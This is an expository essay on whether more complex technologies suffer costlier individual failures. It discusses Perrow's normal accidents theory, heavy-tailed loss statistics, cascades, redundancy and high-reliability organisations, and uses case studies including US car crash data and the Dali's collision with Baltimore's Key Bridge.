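# System complexity and the cost of a single failure in high-stakes technologies

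## What "complexity" and "failure cost" mean

People often claim that the more complex a technology is, the more harm a single failure does. Familiar accidents make this plausible. A car crash usually hurts a few people, while the crash of an airliner, a far more complex machine, can kill several hundred. A nuclear power station is more complex still, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates that the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan caused about $166 billion in losses.

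The comparison does not show that complexity itself makes accidents worse, because nearly everything else that could make them worse also increases from the car to the reactor. An airliner carries perhaps a hundred times as many people as a car, and a reactor holds radioactive material that neither vehicle carries. In remarks that New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) published, the physicist Max Tegmark came close to the common claim when he said that people learned from their mistakes with fire and cars, but that this is an awful strategy for technologies such as nuclear weapons. He was speaking of powerful technologies, though, and power is different from complexity. The distinction matters for regulating dual-use technology, which serves both beneficial and harmful, often civil and military, purposes. If complexity alone makes failures more harmful, regulators have a reason to be strict with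 complex systems as such, but if the real cause is something else, such as the amount of toxic material a system holds, they would do better to regulate that.

### Complexity, failure and hazard

Engineers use "complexity" in at least two senses. The first is structural and is measured by counting parts, links or paths. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, as the most widely used structural measure in software. The second sense is how hard a system is to understand. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying airliners, counts a system as complex when, without analytical methods, people have trouble understanding how it works, how it fails or what its failures do. This is close to what the sociologist Charles Perrow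 calls "interactive complexity", in which parts can affect one another in ways the designers and operators did not foresee.

The two senses of complexity, number of parts and difficulty of understanding, mostly agree, but a brick wall has thousands of parts and it is easy to see how it would fall down. The second sense suits the claim better because the worry is about failures that nobody foresaw. However, a parts list doesn't show how hard a system is to understand, and two engineers may disagree about it.

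A failure occurs when a system stops doing what it should, or does what it should not, in a way that can cause harm. The FAA uses the word more narrowly, for a component that no longer works as intended, and uses "failure condition" for an effect on the aircraft or on people. If a pump breaks but its spare works, the FAA still calls that a failure, although it may harm no one. When assessing harm, the relevant failures are those of the whole system.

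Misuse falls outside the definition of failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, where a person uses it for unethical ends, and they link misuse to AI's dual-use character. A system that does exactly what a malicious user wants has not failed, although the safeguards around it may have. A theory about the cost of failures also does not cover harm that involves neither an accident nor a malicious actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of such harm is the disputed argument that interlocking railway timetables, working as designed, helped cause the First World War.

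Hazard is what a system can release if it fails: stored energy, toxic or radioactive material, a pathogen, or access to other systems. It exists whether or not anything goes wrong. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. The example also applies to complexity, though they do not use it that way. The liner is much more complex than the rowboat and much safer for each passenger, but if it sinks, it can drown far more people, mostly because it carries more.

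### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Frequency is how often failures occur per unit of use, such as per flight or per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Severity is the harm done by one failure. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity.

Suppose two technologies are each used a million times a year. One has 1,000 accidents a year, each killing one person. The other has one accident a year on average, which kills 1,000 people. Both have the same expected loss, 1,000 deaths a year or one death per thousand uses, but the severity of each accident is a thousand times greater for the second.

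Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an expected value is not enough for a decision maker who is averse to risk and gives extra weight to the extremes. The operator of the second technology also has far fewer accidents to learn from. If the large accidents occur at random, at an average of one a year, about 37 percent of years will have none, and the operator can point to a clean year although the danger has not changed.

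Many proposals have treated the social cost of an accident as the number of deaths raised to some power above one, which counts one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. With a power of 1.2, it counts as about four times as bad. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) rejects every formula that depends on the number of deaths alone. It argues that accidents are also signals of future trouble, so an accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes people think that more and worse ones are coming.

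Direct cost is the deaths, injuries and damage from the event. Indirect cost comes from the response, such as groundings, shutdowns and lost trade. Usage varies, and *Economic loss*, an entry in the terminology of the UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR), restricts direct economic loss to the value of destroyed physical assets. The nuclear figures of Wheatley and colleagues combine both kinds of cost: property, clean-up, evacuation, lost product, fines and court claims, plus $6 million for each death. It is useful to keep the two kinds apart because a combined total partly measures how a society reacted, so it isn't comparable to a count of deaths in air crashes.

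Official severity scales have a different weakness, because their top class has no upper limit. The FAA's top class, "catastrophic", begins at two deaths for the purposes of a safety assessment, so a failure that kills two people and one that kills 500 fall into the same class. This suits aircraft designers, who want to prevent both, but it is useless for finding out whether one kind of aircraft has worse crashes than another.

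### Four claims that people run together

The sentence "complex systems are more dangerous" can mean any of these:

1. Complex systems fail more often.
2. One failure of a complex system costs more on average.
3. The worst possible failure of a complex system is larger.
4. A complex system causes more loss per unit of service, such as per passenger-mile or per unit of electricity.

The claim is about how severe failures are, both on average and at worst. Evidence about how often systems fail does not settle either part. In *Managing Failure Risks*, Paté-Cornell (2020) denies that complexity necessarily raises the risk of failure. Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which electronics carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, are more complex than classic turbojets and also safer. She notes that redundancy generally increases both complexity and safety, though it helps less when the backup can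 fail for the same reason as the original. Even if all this is true, each remaining failure could be worse than before.

Regulators try to make failures rarer as their severity increases. Under FAA guidance, hazardous failure conditions should be extremely remote, and catastrophic ones should be so improbable that none is expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Where such rules work, the events with the largest possible losses are the rarest, so a low accident rate is not evidence that an accident would be mild.

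Loss per unit of service can also be lower for the technology with the worse accidents. If the technology with one large accident a year delivered ten times as much service as the other, its loss per unit of service would be a tenth as high, but each of its accidents would still be a thousand times worse.

Average severity can mislead because it covers only the accidents that still happen. Imagine 100 accidents a year, of which 99 kill one person each and one kills 100. The average is about two deaths per accident. A new safeguard makes the system more complex and prevents 90 of the small accidents, but not the large one. The average rises to almost eleven deaths per accident, even though total deaths fall from 199 to 109. Accidents in the more complex system are about five times as severe on average, but only because the safeguard eliminated most of the small ones. Average severity can also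 fall without any improvement in safety, when an industry starts to record minor incidents. Comparisons of averages therefore need to use the same threshold for what counts as an accident and include the number of accidents.

### Heavy tails

Kaplan and Garrick's alternative to a single number is a risk curve, which gives, for each size of loss, the probability that the loss will exceed it. In many technologies most accidents are small and a few are enormous. When a very few large events make up most of the total, the distribution has a heavy tail, and a common model for the curve is the Pareto formula:

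P(X > x) = (x/u)^(-a)

Here X is the loss from one accident, u is the smallest loss the model covers, x is any loss above u, and a is the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the more slowly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

If a = 2, a loss ten times larger is 10² = 100 times rarer. If a = 0.55, roughly the value that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for nuclear accidents after 1980, a loss ten times larger is only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times rarer. A loss a hundred times larger is 10,000 times rarer when a = 2, but only about 13 times rarer when a = 0.55.

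The exponent a determines whether small or large accidents account for most of the total loss. When a = 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so together they add only a tenth as much to the total. When a = 0.55, they are only 3.5 times as rare, so they add nearly three times as much, and the total grows without limit as ever larger losses are included. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives the general rule that the distribution has a finite mean only if the exponent is above 1, and a finite variance only if it is above 2.

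The damage from a real accident is finite because only so many people and buildings are within reach, so the curve must eventually bend down towards what Kaplan and Garrick call the maximum possible damage. An infinite mean in the model is a warning that the average of past losses will keep jumping as the record lengthens, and that one event can outweigh most of the others. Fukushima accounts for close to 60 percent of all the damage in the database that Wheatley and colleagues compiled. The exponent is also uncertain. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) uses a separate list of 216 nuclear incidents and reports values between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the threshold. It gives 0.65 as a possible figure and describes an infinite mean as very likely, but notes that the dataset is small and that the plot never really settles.

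If a is below 1, the worst event largely determines the average, so the claim about complexity and average severity can hardly be tested separately from the claim about the worst case. It is safer to compare the median loss and the shape of the tail, which need not move together. Wheatley and colleagues found that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median nuclear loss fell while the tail grew heavier.

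### What rises along with complexity

At least five other factors tend to increase as systems become more complex, and each can raise the cost of a failure by itself.

Failure cost depends partly on size, since the loss of a larger aircraft or plant destroys more. It also depends on hazard. A tank with a hundred tonnes of chlorine can do more harm than a tank with one tonne, even if both have the same valves and gauges. The number of people exposed matters too, because the same release does more harm in a city than in a desert. In Paté-Cornell's account, the consequences of a reactor accident depend on how much radioactive material escapes, how the weather carries it and how many people are within its reach. The reactor's complexity may affect how much material escapes, but it doesn't affect the weather.

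The cost of a failure also depends on the number of identical copies in use, which is easier to overlook. EEJournal (2016), a trade publication for electronics engineers, pointed out that one driver's error can harm a few people, whereas one engineer's error in a self-driving car could harm thousands. Even a simple fault can do great damage because every car of the model has it.

Finally, a failure can spread through a system's connections to other systems. This factor is hard to separate from complexity, and some writers would count it as part of complexity. One workable approach is to count interactions inside a system as its complexity and links to other systems as a separate factor, but where a system ends is partly a matter of choice.

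Software research shows how badly such factors can mislead. For years researchers tested measures of code complexity by checking whether more complex classes (self-contained units of a program) had more faults, and they did. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) then took class size into account. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2011), none of the measures studied then had any association with proneness to faults. Long classes scored as complex and also had more faults. *Does class size matter?* (2021) again found that size correlated with several of the measures and with the number of defects. The standard remedy is partial correlation, which removes the influence of size statistically and then looks for any remaining association. These studies cover how often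 code goes wrong and not how much harm a fault does, but a third factor can mislead in the same way when complexity is compared with failure cost.

A fair test of the claim would therefore vary complexity while keeping size, hazard, the number of people exposed, the number of copies and outside connections fixed. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) raises a serious objection to this kind of test. Increasing the coupling between parts of a program usually requires writing more lines, so it makes little sense to ask what more coupling would do at a constant number of lines. The objection is strong if size means the number of parts, which is nearly the same as complexity, but much weaker if size means what the system carries or delivers. For example, an engineer can add control systems to a reactor without changing its output or the population around it.

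Comparing a mechanically controlled airliner with a fly-by-wire one that has the same number of seats and the same fuel load is fairly close to a fair test. If the claim about average severity is right, crashes of the fly-by-wire aircraft should on average kill more of the people on board or do more damage on the ground. Such matched pairs are weaker evidence about the worst case, because when the distribution of severity has a heavy tail, a record of a few dozen accidents may not include an extreme one.

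## Why complexity might make one failure worse

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999) sets out the best-known theory linking complexity to accidents. The theory grew out of a position paper on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Most of it concerns whether anyone can prevent accidents in complex systems, so it offers little direct support for the claim that those accidents are worse. The case for greater severity has to come from more specific mechanisms, and at least four are plausible.

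### Perrow's theory

In any system, parts break, people make mistakes and some procedures turn out to be wrong. Designers know this and add spares, buffers and alarms, so a single failure rarely does much harm. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) describes how two or more failures, perhaps quite small, can still interact in a way nobody anticipated and together defeat the safeguards.

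Interactive complexity is Perrow's term for how open a system is to such surprises. It is high when unrelated parts sit close together, one component serves several subsystems, operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings, or nobody fully understands the process. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex because trouble in one stage can upset the other. An assembly line is "linear" because a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

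The number of parts has little to do with whether Perrow considers a system complex. He classes the production of fighter aircraft as linear and universities as complex. The difference is one of degree, since most interactions in every system are linear. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, describes the vulnerable systems as those in which perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear instead of 99 percent.

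Tight coupling, the other property in the theory, is a lack of slack. Processes cannot be delayed, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Operators have few chances to improvise, so designers must think of nearly every safeguard in advance. A university, by contrast, is loosely coupled because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

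Perrow placed about two dozen activities on a chart with these two dimensions:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, DNA research |
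| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, assembly lines, trade schools, junior colleges, single-goal agencies such as the post office | Universities, research firms, mining, military adventures, multi-goal agencies such as welfare departments |

For the activities in the top right cell, complexity makes the trouble hard to understand, and tight coupling leaves no time to work it out.

Perrow calls an event an incident if it damages only a part or a unit, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system. In a component-failure accident, the failures follow a sequence that engineers could anticipate. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in an unanticipated way. *Book Review Normal Accidents* reports that, at a time when US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents and that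 5 to 10 percent of those, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the kind of system in which they occur, and he warns that the word is ["not a statement of frequency"].

Complexity and coupling therefore affect whether people can prevent accidents. The severity of those accidents depends on catastrophic potential, a third condition that is not on the chart. It is the ability to kill hundreds of people at once, or to shorten or cripple the lives of many more. A system can have this potential without being complex. Dams are linear systems, yet the failure of the Vaiont dam in Italy killed 3,000 people by Perrow's count. Universities, by contrast, are complex systems whose mistakes do not kill thousands.

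In the same entry, Perrow lists what a catastrophe requires: a large volume of toxic or explosive material, a spark or the wrong wind, people living nearby who get no warning, and a poor emergency response. He does not list complexity. He also excludes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl from system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in both. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he adds Fukushima and says that complexity and coupling aided such accidents but did not cause them. So by Perrow's own classification, some of the worst industrial accidents on record are not the kind his theory explains. If complexity makes failures worse, it must also do so in accidents that better management would have prevented.

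### Slow diagnosis

When harm builds up over time, the total depends on how long people take to find the problem and stop it. A leak of one tonne a minute releases ten tonnes if the crew closes the right valve after ten minutes, and 120 tonnes if they need two hours. Complexity can lengthen the delay. Perrow writes that in a system accident, people usually cannot understand the interactions for some critical period, partly because they cannot see them and partly because they do not believe what they see.

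His account of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how this can happen. On its way up the Mississippi, the ship grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place and at the wrong depth. The wreck happened to gash the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, flowed faster and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

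The crew had felt only a slight jar and did not learn of the fire for several minutes. They turned water hoses on it, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, and the water spread the oil. A trained fire crew later opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three small gas tanks, stored just inside the door to be exchanged for full ones, had burst in the heat, but the firefighters believed that the oil was giving off explosive gas and abandoned that part of the ship.

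The mistaken diagnoses let the fire run on and led people to do things that made it worse or to stop fighting it. *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains why such mistakes last. Operators start with a tentative picture of what has gone wrong, and if the first few readings fit it, they forget that it was tentative. Later readings that contradict the picture then seem mysterious to them, rather than clues that it is wrong.

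One tanker case is not enough to show that diagnosis is generally slower in complex systems, especially since Perrow chose it because it illustrates his point so well. Slow diagnosis also makes a failure worse only if the harm accumulates. If a tank explodes and releases everything in a second, diagnosing the failure quickly can help with the rescue but cannot reduce the release.

A system can also be designed so that people can limit the effects of a failure without first understanding it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink a ship. An automatic shutdown offers the same advantage if the system is safe once stopped. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its crew has a much greater need to diagnose the failure correctly.

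### Cascades

A failure can also become severe by triggering others. Suppose that each failure triggers R further failures on average. The initial failure causes R failures directly, those cause R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the initial failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 failures when R = 0.5, 10 when R = 0.9 and 100 when R = 0.99. Small changes in R have little effect when R is low. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds an average of 0.5 failures, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

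Complexity matters because R is the number of parts a failure can reach multiplied by the probability that it disables each one. If a failed part can reach nine others and disables each with a probability of 5 percent, R is 0.45 and the expected total number of failed parts is less than two. With 18 connections, R is 0.9 and the expected total is ten, so doubling the connections makes the average cascade more than five times as large. Tight coupling also increases R, because a lack of slack raises the probability that a failure disables each part it reaches.

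Most cascades are much shorter than the average of 100 failures. If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent rare events, about 37 percent of cascades at R = 0.99 stop at the initial failure. A few very long cascades account for most of the average. At exactly R = 1, cascade sizes have a heavy tail with an exponent of 0.5, and the mean is infinite. This exponent is close to the 0.55 that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for nuclear losses, but the similarity doesn't show that reactor accidents are branching cascades. Other processes also produce heavy tails, and the nuclear losses are measured in dollars rather than failed parts.

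The formula rests on strong assumptions:

- R is the same at every stage of the cascade.
- The supply of parts that can still fail never runs out.
- Nobody intervenes to stop the spread.
- If the total is to stand for severity, each failure does about the same harm.

Real systems violate all of these assumptions. They have a limited number of parts, and operators can disconnect some of them, so the formula may overstate long cascades. It may also understate them, because surviving parts often have to carry the load of failed ones, which raises R as the cascade grows. The formula does not apply above R = 1, where a cascade may continue until it runs out of parts or someone stops it.

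*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes a physical cascade. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded. The other two engines still gave enough thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, and the crew lost normal control of the aircraft. Downer argues that any part holding a lot of electrical, chemical or kinetic energy can start such a cascade. This makes it hard to attribute the damage to complexity alone, because an engine with less energy would have thrown less shrapnel, however complex the aircraft was.

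Complex systems can also be designed to limit how far a failure spreads. Aircraft designers put engines in casings meant to contain broken fan blades, and they run the in-flight entertainment on different computers from the flight systems. Perrow recommends the same approach on a larger scale. A network of modules can be as complex as an integrated system, but a failure in one module is less likely to bring down the rest.

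The start of the year 2000 gave some evidence on how far failures spread between systems. Many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off failures around the world. Perrow reports that the many failures that occurred remained isolated, and concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. Conditions favoured containing failures, though, because organisations had spent years repairing their systems and were watching for trouble.

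### Common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, many parts or copies fail together because they share a fault or face the same stress, so the failure need not spread from one to the next. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost this way on its first flight in 1996. As Downer recounts, the software in its guidance computer generated a number too large for the system to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which failed in the same way a few milliseconds later.

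A shared fault can make one event much worse without raising the expected number of failures. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about one fails each year. If they fail only because of a shared fault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling them all each year, all 1,000 fail together about once in a thousand years, and none fail in the other years. The average is one failure a year in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous failures may also overwhelm repair crews or hospitals that could have handled them one at a time.

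Even a simple fault can do this, as in the earlier case of a fault shared by every car of a model. Complexity contributes less directly. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that complex systems are more likely to contain undetected design errors, because engineers cannot analyse or test them thoroughly before use. An undetected error is then present in every copy of the design.

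Safety equipment can add shared weaknesses to a system. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that potential common-mode failures were "the result of adding complexity to system designs". Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

Engineers try to avoid shared faults by making the spares different. They may give the work to separate teams, require different programming languages, or measure the same thing in different ways, such as finding an aircraft's altitude from air pressure, radar and satellite signals. Downer reports experiments in which such diversity made systems safer than identical spares did, but not as safe as fully independent spares would have. Teams with similar training tend to produce similar designs, and all the designs must work in the same environment, where a 20-pound swan, for example, will strain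 any engine built to ingest birds of less than four pounds.

### Safeguards that leave the larger failures

*Complexity, Control and Sociological Models*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes high-hazard systems as "relatively safe from single point failures" because of their layers of defence. A larger share of the remaining accidents therefore involves several defences failing together. If these accidents are also larger, the average severity rises as the small ones disappear.

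This can happen without any accident becoming worse, as with the imaginary safeguard that prevented 90 small accidents and left the large one. It would be odd to count that as a harm of complexity, since fewer people die. In a stronger version of the mechanism, safeguards make the remaining accidents larger, which they can do only by changing how people build or run the system.

People may take more risks because they trust the backup. Leveson and colleagues say this contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Its managers launched in cold weather partly because they believed a second O-ring, a seal in the booster rocket, would hold if the first one failed. The first seal's failure led to the failure of the second. Owners who trust their safeguards may also build larger plants or store more material on site. A failure would then do more harm because the plant is larger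 or more hazardous, and the safeguard would be an indirect cause.

Downer notes that watching a stable system for very rare failures is boring and teaches operators little about what to do when one happens. A backup part may also fail unnoticed. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because such a failure could leave the aircraft one further failure away from disaster for long periods.

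These cases make the stronger version believable, but they mostly show how a safeguard can fail to prevent an accident. They don't show that the accident is larger as a result. Testing that would require comparing the sizes of accidents before and after an industry adopted a safeguard, using the same reporting threshold throughout and adjusting for growth in plant size. This mechanism has the weakest support of the four.

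### The dispute over redundancy

Perrow's pessimism depends heavily on the idea that safety measures add complexity, which creates new ways to fail and may even help create new categories of accident. For example, Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

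Paté-Cornell, by contrast, holds that redundancy generally increases both complexity and safety. Simple arithmetic supports her view. If a component and its independent spare each have a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, the probability that both fail is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million. But if just 1 percent of the component's failures also disable its spare, the probability of losing both rises to about one in a million, roughly a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

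Downer accepts that redundancy is useful, and his main objection is to such calculations. He doubts that anyone can measure how independent the spares are, because a part and its spare fail together too rarely to count in a laboratory. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. That confidence in redundancy could have delayed the right diagnosis. The engines restarted once the aircraft dropped below the ash, and it landed safely.

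Spares can also do damage when they fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft, through an explosion or the failure of both engines, is 2.8 percent. With four engines, it is 3.9 percent. The extra engines almost eliminate the danger of losing all power, but they double the number that can explode. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but Downer reports that Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

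Paté-Cornell seems right that redundancy usually helps, though its benefits are easy to overestimate. The dispute is almost entirely about how often systems fail, so it has less bearing on severity than it may appear to. In Downer's example, the accident destroys the aircraft whether it has two engines or four.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that engineers can do more than add redundancy or accept accidents. They call redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer replacing hazardous materials, removing unnecessary complexity and loosening coupling. Replacing a toxic material would reduce the harm from a failure even if the plant stayed just as complex.

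### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers doubted that accidents in such systems were inevitable. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and his colleagues later wrote that such organisations all worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from errors and let the people with the most expertise decide in a crisis.

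One of Perrow's main arguments is that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for debate, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can understand an unexpected interaction. In his view, an organisation can hardly have both. The high-reliability researchers replied that authority can shift between the centre and the people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the navy's chain of command applies, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

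If they are right, good organisation could make failures less severe as well as less frequent. A crew that notices trouble early shortens the delay before diagnosis, and one that contains errors lowers R.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. He saw training that did not work, accidents nobody learned from, and groups that put their own interests ahead of safety. He later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. Perrow is not a neutral source on this result. Leveson and colleagues think readers could take the same near misses as proof of either luck or good defences.

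Dulac and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of their own, arguing that the organisations the high-reliability school studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues also note that La Porte described the people in these organisations as knowing almost everything technical about their work, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. If they are right, the organisations' good results would support Perrow's advice to simplify and decouple.

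Letting a sailor abort a carrier landing is also a special case, because aborting is almost always safer for the aircraft. At a busy airport, according to Leveson and colleagues, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. The pilots' local judgement was not enough, because they could not see the whole system from the cockpit. The researchers had also chosen organisations with good records, so their work cannot show that the practices they found caused those records.

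### Whether evidence could refute the theory

Leveson and colleagues criticise Perrow as well. They say his chart covers the likelihood of accidents but not the hazard, so it cannot rank industries by risk. They are right about the chart, although Perrow treats catastrophic potential separately. They also object that he gives a whole industry one position, when engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design is. For instance, spacecraft designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs, yet Perrow classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled.

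Their argument from accident rates is weaker. They say that if Perrow were right, aircraft would crash often and manufacturing would be safe, but airliners rarely crash while refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. However, Perrow never claimed that system accidents were frequent, and most accidents are component failures. His chart also places chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems, separate from manufacturing.

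However, this defence makes the theory hard to test. If the theory does not predict how often system accidents happen, a long run without one is not evidence against it. An accident may not be evidence either way, because Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe, and investigators of a large accident can usually find someone who did not. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but Perrow says that it was not a normal accident, so the disaster he forecast does not support his theory.

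Perrow saw part of the problem himself. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he concedes that he may have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart partly repeats the accident record it should explain. He proposed examining other systems with more rigorous concepts. Leveson and colleagues would go further and rate each system's actual design instead of its industry. Perrow welcomed one such attempt, on oil refineries.

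The prediction that complex plants will have more system accidents per year than simpler plants of the same kind can be tested, provided that the people who rate the plants' complexity do not know their accident records. It is almost impossible to disprove a theory that predicts only that an accident will happen eventually.

The claims about severity can be tested in the same way. If slow diagnosis makes accidents worse, it should take longer to correctly identify the first fault in more complex plants, and losses should grow with the delay. If cascades make accidents worse, more parts should fail per accident in those plants. If plants with the same hazard show neither difference, these two mechanisms cannot explain why one plant's accidents are worse, even if Perrow is right that nobody can prevent them.

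## Cars, ships and robotaxi fleets

Most car crashes kill no one, but there are so many crashes that cars still kill a great many people. Police in the United States reported about 6.18 million motor vehicle crashes in 2024, according to *Quick Facts 2024*, a summary from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Of these, 36,297 were fatal, and they killed 39,254 people, or 1.08 per fatal crash. There was one death for every 157 reported crashes, and about 107 people died each day.

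New cars are far more complex than those of the 1970s because carmakers have added anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking. The average number of deaths per fatal crash, which was between 1.08 and 1.09 in each year from 2022 to 2024, can't show how these systems affected severity. It excludes crashes that kill nobody, so it cannot fall below one. It may rise if better brakes save the only person who would have died in a crash, because that crash is no longer counted.

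Deaths per mile are more informative, though they combine frequency with severity. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts deaths that year at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA describes this as the second-lowest rate since its records began in 1975. Driving therefore became safer while cars became more complex, but the electronics may not be the reason. The rate rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2022, even though carmakers kept adding electronics. Seat-belt use, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine have also changed since 1975.

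Car electronics may have changed the death rate, but they have not led to a crash that killed hundreds of people. The number of people in and around the vehicles still limits how many can die in one crash.

### The Dali

A large ship can do far more damage than a car, even with few people on board. On 26 March 2024 the Dali, a 984-foot container ship, lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six of the seven road workers repairing potholes on the bridge died.

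The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the first blackout to one loose wire. A plastic label around the wire had kept it from going fully into its socket. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report, gives the sequence:

1. The wire lost contact and a circuit breaker opened. This cut the low-voltage supply, which ran the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps.
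2. The main engine shut down automatically because its cooling water had lost pressure.
3. The crew closed the breakers by hand and restored the low-voltage supply after 58 seconds. In automatic mode, the system would have taken 10 seconds.
4. The generators had been getting their fuel through a flushing pump, which was meant for maintenance and did not restart by itself after a blackout. They ran short of fuel, and the ship lost power again.
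5. The ship swung towards a pier that stood only 200 feet outside the shipping channel. It struck with more than four times the sideways force that the pier could withstand.

This is close to what Perrow means by interactive complexity. One low-voltage supply served the steering, the engine's cooling and the fuel pump, so a fault in a signal wire disabled all three. The monitoring system gave no warning of the fault, because the breaker opened just as it would have if an operator had switched it off. Investigators spent weeks testing the ship before they found the wire. In the NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025), the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, compares the search to hunting for a loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower.

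However, slow diagnosis probably added little to the harm. The crew restored power without knowing about the wire, and the NTSB judged their response timely, but the ship was too close to the bridge for them to prevent the collision.

The ship's complex systems also included proper fuel pumps, with spares, that restarted automatically, but the crew was not using them. CBS News' *Maryland finalizes $2.25 billion settlement with owners, operators of ship* reports that a federal indictment alleges the ship would have regained power in time to pass under the bridge if it had been using those pumps. The shipbuilder, Hyundai, makes the same argument in CoastTV's *Maryland reaches $2.25B settlement in Francis Scott Key Bridge collapse case*, but it has an interest in doing so because Maryland is still pursuing a claim against it. If the allegation is right, Perrow would probably not count the collapse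 as a system accident, because the operator had made an avoidable mistake.

### What the collapse cost

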